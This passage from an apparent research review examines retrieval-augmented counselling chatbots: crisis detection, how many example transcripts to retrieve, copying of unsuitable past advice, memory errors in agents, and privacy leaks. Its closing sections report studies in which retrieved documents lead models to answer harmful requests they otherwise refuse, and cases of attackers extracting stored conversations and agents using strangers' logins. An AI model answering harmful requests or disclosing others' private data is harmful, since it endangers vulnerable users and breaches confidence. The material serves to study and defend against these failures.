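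Karmiris counts his system's false alarms but not the crises it missed, which matter more. A narrow rule will miss some crises. For example, Campellone and colleagues trained Woebot's classifier to detect a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of harm, so it might have missed a user who only hinted at suicide. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot in the review, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance.

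Human review can make a sensitive safety alert more tolerable. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the person. But two hours is a long time in an emergency, so the chatbot's first reply still matters. A developer could always show the fixed emergency contacts and let the model add one question about whether the person is safe now. None of these studies tested that combination.

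## How many example dialogues to retrieve, and how similar they should be

A chatbot's developer must choose k, the number of stored texts that go into the prompt, and how closely those texts should resemble the client's message. Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) varied both in *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?*, an early direct test of example dialogues, but the conversations were role-play rather than counselling.

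### Random, similar and identical examples

Pu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie on six fictional characters, with a store of 800 Chinese dialogues by human writers. Each model received a description of a character and the conversation so far, and had to write the character's next line. The researchers chose examples at random, by the cosine similarity of embeddings, or by repeating the current conversation with a different expert-written reply each time. They trained a scoring model to rate the replies from 0 to 1 for consistency with the character, logic, interest and natural speech.

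| Added to the character and conversation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.345 |
| Five examples with the same conversation | 0.094 | 0.193 | 0.340 |
| Five random examples | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.487 |
| Five similar examples | 0.156 | 0.243 | 0.500 |
| Written instructions, no examples | 0.191 | 0.476 | 0.519 |
| Instructions and five random examples | 0.222 | 0.470 | 0.544 |

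Pu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between random and similar examples, though similar examples did slightly better with two of the three models. They still conclude that random examples work best, based on variety, which they measured across five replies to the same conversation. The differences in variety were tiny, and only Ernie's was significant (0.706 against 0.698). Variety across possible replies also doesn't help a client, who receives only one.

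More examples generally helped. Without instructions, GPT-3.5 needed seven random examples to match its score with instructions alone, and Ernie needed nine. GPT-4 did not match its instructions-only score even with 11 examples. Its average score across six values of k, the number of examples, was 0.227, no better than its score with five. The comparison favoured the instructions because the researchers had picked the best of many candidates, but retrieved transcripts should still have to beat a baseline of a few sentences of guidance.

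It's less clear how the examples helped. When the researchers shuffled the order of the turns and the words within them, 37% to 75% of the average gain remained, depending on the model. So some of the benefit came from vocabulary or general style rather than from how one speaker answered another. A chatbot given ten counselling transcripts might likewise sound more like a counsellor without picking up any of the counsellor's judgement.

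The scoring model's scores are also weak evidence of quality. They had a correlation of only 0.378 with the researchers' ratings, and the model's training data included dialogues from the store, so it may have favoured replies that resembled the examples. The researchers' rating guidelines gave credit for surprising replies, and it is doubtful that surprise makes a reply better in a conversation about suicide.

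### Why identical conversations led to copying

Of the three methods, using examples that shared the current conversation gave the worst quality with all three models. Pu and colleagues suggest that these examples contained the least information, since the same text appeared five times and only the last line changed.

The experts had written only five replies for each conversation, so a prompt with more than five examples had to repeat some of them. The models' output then moved closer to the stored replies until it reproduced them completely. Language models continue patterns, and the prompt showed the same conversation followed by the same reply several times, so when the conversation appeared again at the end, the most likely continuation was one of those replies. Telling GPT-3.5 to refer to the examples raised its score mostly because it copied them.

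Copying did little harm here because the experts had written the replies for this exact conversation. In counselling, two people can type the same words and need different answers. "I can't do this any more" might be about an exam, a marriage or being alive. If the search uses only the latest message, it could return several examples with the same wording but replies meant for people with different problems.

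### What each extra example adds

A larger k makes it more likely that at least one suitable example reaches the prompt, but it also brings in more unsuitable ones. The Dutch helpline trial gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. Of the 64 well-timed searches, 53 (83%) returned something usable among five suggestions. If every suggestion has the same independent chance *p* of being usable, then

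$$P(\text{at least one usable})=1-(1-p)^k$$

and 83% at k = 5 implies that *p* is about 0.30. The average number of unusable suggestions is k(1 − *p*).

| k | Chance of at least one usable | Average number unusable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 66% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 83% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 97% | 7.0 |

Retrieving ten examples instead of five raises the chance of a usable suggestion by 14 percentage points but doubles the number of unusable ones. The real trade-off is probably worse, because lower-ranked examples tend to match less well. The examples' advice can also conflict, and the number of pairs that might disagree rises from ten to 45.

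*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) describes the same trade-off for factual questions, where only a few passages are relevant and retrieving more adds noise. The best k therefore depends on how well the search ranks passages. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at about three documents with ColBERT, a strong embedding-based search, but kept rising up to five with the weaker BM25. If the search usually ranks the best text first, extra documents only dilute it, but with a poor search, more documents are needed to include it.

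Search is fairly poor at finding similar counselling conversations, which is a reason to retrieve more of them (a larger k). But the model then has to pick out the suitable ones. When the question is factual, it can recognise the right passage because only that passage answers it. In counselling, several unsuitable transcripts may all look like reasonable answers to the client's message.

### Models that improve and models that decline

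How much unsuitable texts hurt also depends on the model. In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared models on general and biomedical questions and found that a model's tolerance of irrelevant text largely determined whether retrieving more passages helped. Changing the search method, the reranker or the prompt affected the scores but not this pattern.

In a 2024 draft of the same work, Hsia and colleagues varied the number of retrieved passages from 1 to 50. GPT-3.5 and Google's FLAN models generally improved until at least ten passages and then levelled off. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku did best with fewer than five and then declined. Claude Haiku could accept by far the longest prompts, but it did consistently worse with retrieved passages than without. Some models eventually scored lower than they had without retrieval, even when one of the passages contained the answer.

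Part of the decline may come from the scoring. Hsia and colleagues used F1, which here rewards words an answer shares with the reference and penalises extra ones. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) found that answers grew longer as k rose from one to five. The added length lowered F1, although the answers contained as much of the correct wording.

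Only some newer models handle long prompts better. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models with the three best-matching pages of a long document and with every page. Five models scored 3.4 to 13.3 percentage points lower with every page, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 improved, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. Even the best results with every page were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the pages that held the evidence.

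Length alone shouldn't be a problem for a handful of short excerpts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a median loss of 10.4 points in accuracy across 26 models when prompts grew from about 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Five excerpts of four messages each come to a few hundred words. A system that retrieves whole sessions, or a client's full history, could reach lengths at which accuracy falls.

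Retrieving more text can make answers less faithful without much change in their relevance score. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) reports a test of a small model in which only k, the number of items retrieved, changed. Faithfulness to the retrieved text held fairly steady at low values of k and dropped once k passed ten, while the relevance score barely changed. That score measured only how similar the answer was to the question, so an unsupported answer on the right subject could still score well.

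### Five copies of one piece of advice

The calculation for the Dutch helpline assumed that the suggestions were independent, but the nearest texts in a store are often near-duplicates. The helpline's 2021 system used overlapping segments, so a single exchange could fill all five places in the results. Retrieving ten segments instead of five might then only add more near-duplicates.

Repetition could also mislead the model. Suppose a girl asks whether to tell her parents that she is suicidal, and all five retrieved excerpts encourage it. Their agreement carries some weight if five counsellors reached that view independently, but none if the excerpts come from the same chat. The prompt looks much the same in both cases, so the model could repeat the advice with undue confidence, even though her father may be the reason she is in danger.

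In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) tested whether models treat repetition as agreement. He gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. Distinct documents changed the models' answers in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases in 70% to 77%.

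The difference was in the same direction for all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from web pages, some barely relevant, so cleaner writing may explain part of the difference. For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents were more persuasive when there were only one or two, but the paraphrases became more persuasive as the number grew. Starting with one document on each side weakened the effect of repetition, though not consistently in the smaller models.

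Ross and colleagues found almost no effect of repetition on 1,900 questions about invented events. Going from one document to five copies or paraphrases changed the share of correct answers by less than four percentage points in either direction. But a made-up fact has no competing answer, so repetition had little chance to change which answer the model chose. Whether to tell one's parents is closer to Naphade's contested questions, so I expect retrieved advice to behave more like his documents.

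When Ross and colleagues instead used five documents from different genres, such as news and blogs, correct answers rose by 11 to 24 points, which they attribute to diversity. A simpler explanation is that every set of five included an encyclopaedia article, the genre from which the models answered most accurately. In a test on 551 questions, an encyclopaedia article alone gave 70% to 85% correct answers, depending on the model, compared with 77% to 88% for all five genres on the main set of 1,900 questions. For the largest model, the article alone did slightly better than all five genres. Much of the gain may therefore come from having one clear text in the prompt.

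### Selecting for variety

The standard way to avoid near-duplicates is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks texts one at a time, and each time takes the text *d* with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(q,d)-(1-\lambda)\max_{s\in S}\text{sim}(d,s)$$

where *q* is the query, *S* is the set of texts already chosen, and λ sets how much relevance counts against repetition. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the search has already picked one transcript. A near-copy of it has a similarity of 0.88 to the client's message and 0.97 to the first transcript, so it scores 0.616 − 0.291 = 0.325. A different conversation, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, scores 0.560 − 0.180 = 0.380 and takes the second place.

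Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that choosing varied passages with maximal marginal relevance (MMR) helped only when the store was repetitive. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on factual questions that each required two separate passages, and gave it five passages per question. When the store had few duplicates, the model gave the exact answer 50.8% of the time with plain similarity search and 47.6% with MMR. After the researchers added many near-copies, accuracy fell to 41.7% with similarity search but stayed about the same with MMR, at 47.8%.

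Half of those copies duplicated passages the question needed, so the test was deliberately harsh. Overlapping windows, a more natural source of repetition, had a smaller effect. At 75% overlap, the share of needed passages found by similarity search fell by up to four percentage points. The Dutch segments overlapped by 80%, so a helpline with a similar store has reason to remove duplicates.

Brouillette and colleagues propose a rule that uses MMR only when the top results contain fewer distinct texts than the question needs. The rule scored within 0.1 points of the better method in both conditions. However, a counselling message doesn't require a fixed number of passages, so a developer would have to use judgement to set the threshold.

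Reranking with a second model, as in the negation tests, helped more than adding variety. After reranking, the top five results contained 89.6% of the needed passages, and adding MMR lowered this to 84.6%.

MMR also has a weakness with advice, because it compares embeddings rather than recommendations. It can select two transcripts in which counsellors recommend the same step in different words. It may also discard the only transcript in which a counsellor advises against that step, because embeddings often miss negation and can make the transcript look like a near-copy of one recommending the step. A helpline could guard against this by labelling each stored reply with its recommendation and allowing only one or two examples of each.

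### No test of k and safety in counselling

No published counselling study appears to have varied the number of retrieved transcripts while measuring safety. The systems described so far each used a fixed number between two and five. Outside counselling, unsafe answers to harmful requests can become more common as the number of retrieved documents rises.

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared two and three retrieved examples in emotional-support conversations. With three examples, the average score of their trained 7-billion-parameter model rose from 8.44 to 8.63, and it improved on every quality they scored. But they compared only these two amounts, and a model with a higher average could still give a few dangerous replies.

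A helpline could run the missing test without involving clients. It could generate replies to difficult past messages using zero, one, three, five and ten transcripts, with and without near-duplicates, and have counsellors check the replies for specific harms. Until someone does this, there is more reason to retrieve a few carefully chosen transcripts than to add more in the hope that one fits.

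## When a model repeats a past case that does not fit

Pu and colleagues' models began to copy stored replies when every example in the prompt contained the same conversation as the current one. Studies of AI agents have found a milder version of this effect even when the inputs aren't identical. Agents are language models that carry out tasks, such as writing and running code, and many store their past tasks to retrieve later. None of the agent studies tested counselling. But most of their tasks have a right answer, so these studies can show when a past case does harm, which the counselling studies mostly couldn't.

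### Similar tasks, similar outputs

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an effect they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent's job | Tasks | Past tasks retrieved | How they compared tasks | How they compared outputs |
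|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records | 2,392 | 4 | Cosine similarity of embeddings | Score from a program that detects copied code |
| Planning a car's path for the next few seconds | 2,000 | 1 | Distance between the cars' states, goals and recent paths | Distance between the planned paths |
| Identifying attacks on a computer network | 1,200 | 3 | Average difference across features of the traffic | Similarity of embeddings |

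For all three agents, average output similarity rose with average task similarity. The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its store would also produce outputs like the stored ones. The paper's appendix also describes the driving measure as a comparison with the correct path, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

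Changing what the store contains gives better evidence. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the paths in the driving agent's starting store, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it saved nothing new. The agent was evidently using the stored paths, rather than producing similar ones by coincidence.

### How a mistake spreads

An agent that saves its own outputs can turn one mistake into many. It saves a faulty output, retrieves and follows it on a similar task, then saves the new faulty output too. On the next similar task, it may retrieve either one. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They measured its effect by varying what the agents saved.

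| What the agent saved | Hospital records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting store | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

All three agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, though the difference was clear for only two of them. Xiong and colleagues also ran versions of the driving agent that retrieved the same past tasks but with the correct paths in place of the agent's own. The agent that saved everything fell further and further behind its corrected version. The agent that saved only paths close to the correct one started behind its corrected version but had caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

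A fixed store of human counsellors' transcripts can't deteriorate like this, though a chatbot may repeatedly follow a bad reply in it. The store can deteriorate if the chatbot adds its own conversations. Counselling has no answer key, so the developer would have to rely on client ratings or an LLM judge to choose which conversations to save. In the driving test, the agent did worse when it saved the cases a language model approved than when it saved nothing.

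Deleting bad records also depends on judging them accurately. Xiong and colleagues removed records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When they used correct answers as the standard, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged both what to save and what to delete, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

A helpline could delete suggestions that counsellors keep rejecting, but it would need far more data than the Dutch trial produced. Counsellors in that trial saw at most 940 suggestions from a store of 91,252, so few can have come up even five times.

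### Errors that return after deletion

Some agents also store general lessons drawn from their past tasks. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a mistaken lesson can return after it is deleted. They call this "error reproduction". Suppose a counselling chatbot reads several successful chats, stores the rule "encourage clients to raise the problem with their partner", and follows it in ten more chats. If a supervisor then deletes the rule but the ten chats remain, the chatbot may well draw the same rule from them again.

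Their remedy is to keep the original records, write new guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. They tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. The method succeeded on 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved only past records, 49.0% for one that retrieved only stored lessons, and 49.3% for one that used both.

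The winning agent also learned from past results which kind of guidance to write, so not all of its lead comes from discarding the guidance. In a narrower comparison, where the agent wrote guidance and either kept or discarded it, discarding it still did better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points.

The evidence that errors pass from one lesson to another is weaker. In most of the six settings that Wang and colleagues examined, lessons with a "parent" linked to failure were more likely to be linked to failure themselves. Difficult tasks could explain this, because an agent facing them would retrieve certain lessons and fail regardless of their content. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association.

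Bad guidance also did little immediate harm in a small test of 30 tasks. The agent succeeded on 23% of tasks without guidance, 40% with sound guidance and 20% with deliberately wrong guidance, which is about one task fewer than with no guidance. This is less reassuring for counselling, where one dangerous suggestion can matter more than several helpful ones.

Even so, there is a good reason to keep the original transcript instead of a rule drawn from it. The rule about partners leaves out why the advice suited those chats, while a full transcript may include the client saying that her partner is kind.

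### Why copying comes easily

The model's internal workings may be part of the explanation. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied how three small models come to answer from their training or from the prompt. One test question was which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The correct answer is Antarctica, but the prompt could include a sentence that placed the ridge in the Americas, or one that mentioned the Americas in an irrelevant context, such as gardening.

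The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while reading, for thousands of such sentences. They subtracted the average activations for the direct false claims from the average for the irrelevant mentions. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activations made it rely more on its own knowledge, and subtracting a multiple made it copy more.

Multiplying the push towards copying by 3 was enough to make the models copy, while the push towards recall had to be multiplied by 30 to restore their own answer. Pushing towards copying worked at all three prompt positions the researchers tried and hardly affected fluency, whereas pushing towards recall worked only at the false answer and made the text less fluent.

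Copying was "easier" in that it took a smaller push, not in that the push worked more often. On one set of questions, the small push got Google's Gemma 2 to copy up to 34% of the time, while the large push got it to give its own correct answer up to 66% of the time.

The researchers used models with only one or two billion weights, prompted them to copy the answer if the text contained one, and chose questions on which the models were able to copy. Pandey's small model, by contrast, often produced answers unrelated to the retrieved passage. So models don't always copy, but once a model relies on the retrieved text, it may be hard to get it to use what it learned in training again.

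A model may well have learned in training that a counsellor should find out whether a client is safe with someone before suggesting a difficult conversation with that person. A retrieved transcript can still show a fluent, sympathetic counsellor who appears to skip this basic precaution.

### Advice that was right for someone else

An invented case shows how this could happen. Anna writes to a helpline about her partner. Early in the chat, the counsellor asks whether she is ever afraid of him, and she says no, he just sulks. Twenty messages later she writes, "I'm walking on eggshells. We argue about money and I've stopped saying anything." The counsellor replies, "Could you pick an evening when the children are asleep and tell him how these arguments leave you feeling?" The advice is reasonable for Anna, and she gives the chat a high rating.

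A year later, Maria writes to a chatbot that searches the helpline's old chats. "I'm walking on eggshells with my partner," she says. "We fight about money and I've stopped saying anything." She leaves out that he choked her the last time she brought up money. She may be ashamed, or may not think of it as violence.

The search ranks Anna's exchange first because the two messages are almost the same. The system stores chats in five-message segments, so the retrieved text leaves out the counsellor's question about fear, which came 20 messages earlier. The model receives only an exchange in which a woman describes Maria's problem and a counsellor replies. Its reply reads, "That sounds exhausting. Could you pick an evening when the children are asleep and tell him how these arguments leave you feeling?"

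This reply has three faults. The first is that its question copies the counsellor's sentence. The copying alone does Maria no harm, and a program that counts shared word sequences would detect it. Counsellors at the Dutch helpline also copied some suggestions, after judging whether they suited the person.

The second fault is a transferred fact, where the reply attributes a detail from the past case to the client. Maria has no children, so if a reply mentions them, she may stop trusting a chatbot that seems to have confused her with someone else. The quotation that Phi-3 invented could be a fault of this kind. A developer can test for transferred facts by checking each personal detail in a reply against what the client has written.

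The third fault is that the advice depends on conditions that no longer hold. If Maria follows it, she will be alone with a violent man and raise the subject that led to the last attack. Suppose the chatbot had instead written, "Might it help to tell him, at a calm moment, how you feel about the arguments?" This reply doesn't copy a sentence or mention children, but it's just as dangerous. It would pass a faithfulness check because it agrees with the transcript, and it would pass a check against Maria's messages because she hasn't mentioned the violence.

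Only a question such as "Do you ever feel afraid of him?" could reveal the problem. A chatbot without the transcript might also fail to ask it, so we can't blame retrieval for every reply like this. But experience-following suggests that the transcript makes the bad advice more likely.

Agents have shown the third fault in tests. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in a simulated science lab. Its memory supplied a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports a related failure in programming, where agents applied patterns that had worked before but broke the new task's requirements.

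*STRATA* links a stored procedure to a contrasting one, with a warning about the difference. This raised the score on the science tasks from 78.7 to 89.8 when the researchers added the links by hand, and to 96.7 when a rule added them. In a helpline's store, Anna's exchange could be linked to one in which the partner was violent and the counsellor helped the client plan for her safety. The model might still not follow the warning, since *STRATA* found that it didn't always do so.

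A helpline could also record the conditions under which advice was given. *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) treats this as a choice, made when an experience is saved, about which conditions the agent must keep so that it can later judge whether the experience is comparable to a new case. For Anna's exchange, a counsellor could add the note "client had said she was not afraid of her partner". The note could prompt a model to ask Maria whether she is afraid of hers. Counsellors could add such notes while reviewing the messages that the search returns most often.

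### When the copied detail is private

Copying from a past conversation can also leak another client's details. The mention of sleeping children reveals almost nothing about Anna, but a chatbot could repeat a more sensitive detail in the same way.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, showed that an attacker can extract text from a store of real conversations. They used 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, with versions of Meta's Llama and GPT-3.5 writing the replies. With some models, nearly half of the attacks produced a reply that repeated stored text exactly or almost exactly.

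Retrieving up to four conversations per message instead of one did not substantially increase the leakage, so a helpline can't protect its clients just by retrieving fewer. Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval made the models less likely to reveal their training data, but this helps little if a helpline's most sensitive material is in the database the model retrieves from.

The models are old, and newer ones may resist such attempts better. But a chatbot can also reveal private details when answering an ordinary question. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on medical questions, each with a patient's notes in the prompt. The notes contained no names, but the researchers had added sensitive details, such as untreated depression or living in a car, that together could identify the patient.

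Med42, a medical model with 8 billion weights, revealed at least one of these details in 72.8% of its answers. Further training on suitable answers cut this to 38.9% and made the answers more useful. Adding randomness to its word choice cut the rate to 20.5%, but the usefulness score fell from 3.87 to 3.03 out of 5.

These rates are probably higher than those a counselling chatbot would produce. Guan and colleagues wrote the questions so that using the private details would improve the answer. The program that detected leaks also flagged many answers that contained none. It found 90.7% of the leaks that human annotators had marked and had an F1 score of 75.3%, which together imply that about a third of the answers it flagged were false positives.

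Some details would be harmless if the answer went only to the patient's own doctor. But when a chatbot retrieves a stranger's transcript, repeating any detail that could identify the stranger is a breach of confidence.

Telling the model whose information it is reading may help. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared store of login details. When the store mixed many users' logins, the agents often retrieved someone else's but rarely used it. When the store held only a single login, which belonged to a stranger but was presented as the user's own, the agents used it in 80% to 94% of runs. In a paired comparison, naming the owner beside each login cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to one.

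A counselling chatbot's prompt could likewise say that the transcripts come from other people. This may work less well than it did with logins, because a login clearly belongs to one person, while a detail about children or money can end up in a reply unnoticed. The instruction also doesn't address the third fault, since the model could treat Anna as a different person and still repeat her counsellor's advice to Maria when it doesn't suit her.

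The safest way to stop a model from repeating details of a past case is to keep them out of the prompt. A store could hold only counsellors' replies, rewritten without personal facts, much like the example replies in Feng and colleagues' narrative therapist. But the model would then have even less information about when each reply was suitable.

### When the record is the client's own

Several of these judgements are reversed when the system retrieves from the same client's earlier sessions. If Maria has already told the chatbot about the violence, it should bring that fact into the new conversation. The system is meant to carry such facts forward, and repeating them to her does not disclose them to a stranger.

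In *DMT-CBT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated cognitive behavioural therapist. During each session, it updates a structured record of the client's beliefs, emotions, progress and homework. In the next session, it retrieves the parts relevant to the current stage of therapy.

The researchers compared this running record against using no memory and against a summary that a language model extracted from the transcript after the session. They simulated 20 clients, each in six interpersonal styles, and picked one reply after each of the five gaps between sessions, for 600 replies in all. Two LLM judges counted a reply as faulty if it contradicted the earlier session, invented an event or left out something clinically important.

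| Memory | Recall of the client's state (1 to 5), GPT-4o-mini / Qwen3-Max as judge | Faulty replies, GPT-4o-mini / Qwen3-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 / 1.00 | 100% / 100% |
| Summary extracted after the session | 3.78 / 3.52 | 54% / 42% |
| Running record | 4.48 / 4.00 | 38% / 34% |

The 100% is almost guaranteed, because Liu and colleagues chose points in the conversation where a good reply needed information from the previous session. The comparison between the summary and the running record is fairer, but it probably favours the record. The judges used the structured state saved after each session as their standard, and that state seems to contain much the same information as the record.

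More than a third of the replies based on the running record were still faulty. The clients were simulated, and Liu and colleagues say the system is not meant for crises. The study is decent evidence that a client's own record makes replies more faithful to her history, but not that it makes them safe.

A client's own record can also go out of date. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a simple example from a game in which the controls reverse between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level. The agent had noted the direction as a fact, not something to check each time. A record such as "partner is supportive" could mislead a chatbot in the same way if the partner has since become violent. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask again before giving advice that depends on such a record.

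A chatbot can bring up even a correct memory at the wrong time. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether a user's stored information affects answers on unrelated subjects. This could be dangerous for Maria. If she asks the chatbot for help with a budget while her partner is looking at the screen, a reply that mentions what he did to her would show him that she has told someone.

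## Harmful questions answered after harmless documents are retrieved

A past case that doesn't fit the current one can lead a model to give bad advice. Retrieved text can also make a model more likely to answer questions that companies train it to refuse, such as how to build a weapon or harm oneself. This can happen even when nothing in the text answers the question. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies that retrieved encyclopaedia articles and web pages, so it applies only indirectly to counselling transcripts.

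### Five paragraphs from Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs that BM25 retrieved from English Wikipedia. The questions covered 16 kinds of harm, including malware, fraud, physical harm and unqualified medical advice. A safety classifier from Meta labelled each answer safe or unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without the paragraphs to 9.2% with them.

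Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers also checked the paragraphs. They called a set of five unsafe if at least one paragraph contained a harmful answer to the question. Only 5.3% of the sets did, or about 296 of the 5,592. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions that came with an unsafe set and to 7.9% of the other 5,296:

$$296\times 0.315\approx 93\qquad 5296\times 0.079\approx 418\qquad \frac{418}{418+93}\approx 82\%$$

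So 82% of its unsafe answers followed safe paragraphs, mostly because unsafe sets were rare. That share doesn't by itself show that safe paragraphs do harm, since it was 71% for Gemma-7B even though safe paragraphs made that model slightly safer. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence of harm.

| Unsafe answers | No paragraphs | Safe paragraphs | Unsafe paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
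| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This is roughly true across the whole list, but a refusal test without retrieval doesn't distinguish among the safest models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two smallest Llama models all gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieved paragraphs, yet with safe paragraphs the Llama models gave them about eleven times as often as Claude.

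Gemma's rates may be low because it is less capable. On harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, it refused 22% of the time and got 42.5% right, while the other models got 64% to 78% right.

Some of the "safe" paragraphs may also have been harmful. A paragraph counted as unsafe only if two models agreed, and the researchers then corrected false alarms by hand. This procedure is better at clearing harmless paragraphs than at finding harmful ones the models missed.

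A single paragraph noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to increase the number of unsafe answers. An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe paragraphs. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, for instance by turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading the police. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only the paragraphs.

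They suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions but not to refuse to summarise sources, so a model that treats a harmful question as a summarising task may answer as helpfully as it can. This is a guess based on reading examples, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have tested parts of the explanation.

### Separating the answer from the topic

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) distinguished documents that answer a harmful question from those that only share its subject. They asked five open models the same 346 questions under four conditions. The model received no documents, one Wikipedia article containing the answer, two or three articles on the topic without the answer, or up to three random articles on subjects such as gardens and birds.

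The researchers measured how often the reply contained the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
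| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers also voted on whether each reply was harmful. All five models gave the most harmful replies when the prompt contained the answer and the fewest with random articles. Compared with no documents, on-topic articles clearly raised the rate of harmful replies for Qwen and raised it slightly for Phi-4. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the rate was about the same or lower.

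Qwen behaved much as An and colleagues had described. Without documents, it refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent. With on-topic articles, it replied that they didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway. With random articles, it said only that they didn't contain the information. On-topic articles raised the share of Qwen's replies that gave the specific information requested by only 1.4 percentage points, or about five replies, so many of the additional harmful replies were probably vaguer than the questioner wanted.

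Forty of the questions were about suicide or self-harm. Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies to these when they had an article with the answer, while the other three models stayed relatively safe. This is the most worrying result for a helpline, though it is based on few questions.

The three classifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.66 for one pair and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two. On questions about suicide, Google's ShieldGemma marked 22.5% of replies as unsafe and Meta's LlamaGuard marked 11.8%. All three showed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates.

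The low rates with random articles are less reassuring than they look, because the prompt told the models to use only the documents and they often declined because the documents lacked the information. When asked about a way of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents called the subject inappropriate and suggested contacting local authorities or support organisations. With random articles, it replied that the documents were about gardening. Both replies count as safe, but the one about gardening would have been almost as bad as the "insufficient local data" message from Karmiris's system if the question had come from someone considering suicide.

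### Whether it matters what the system retrieves

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) turned five models into agents that could search Wikipedia or the web, and found that the agents refused fewer harmful requests than the same models without search. They hold that this decline in safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself".

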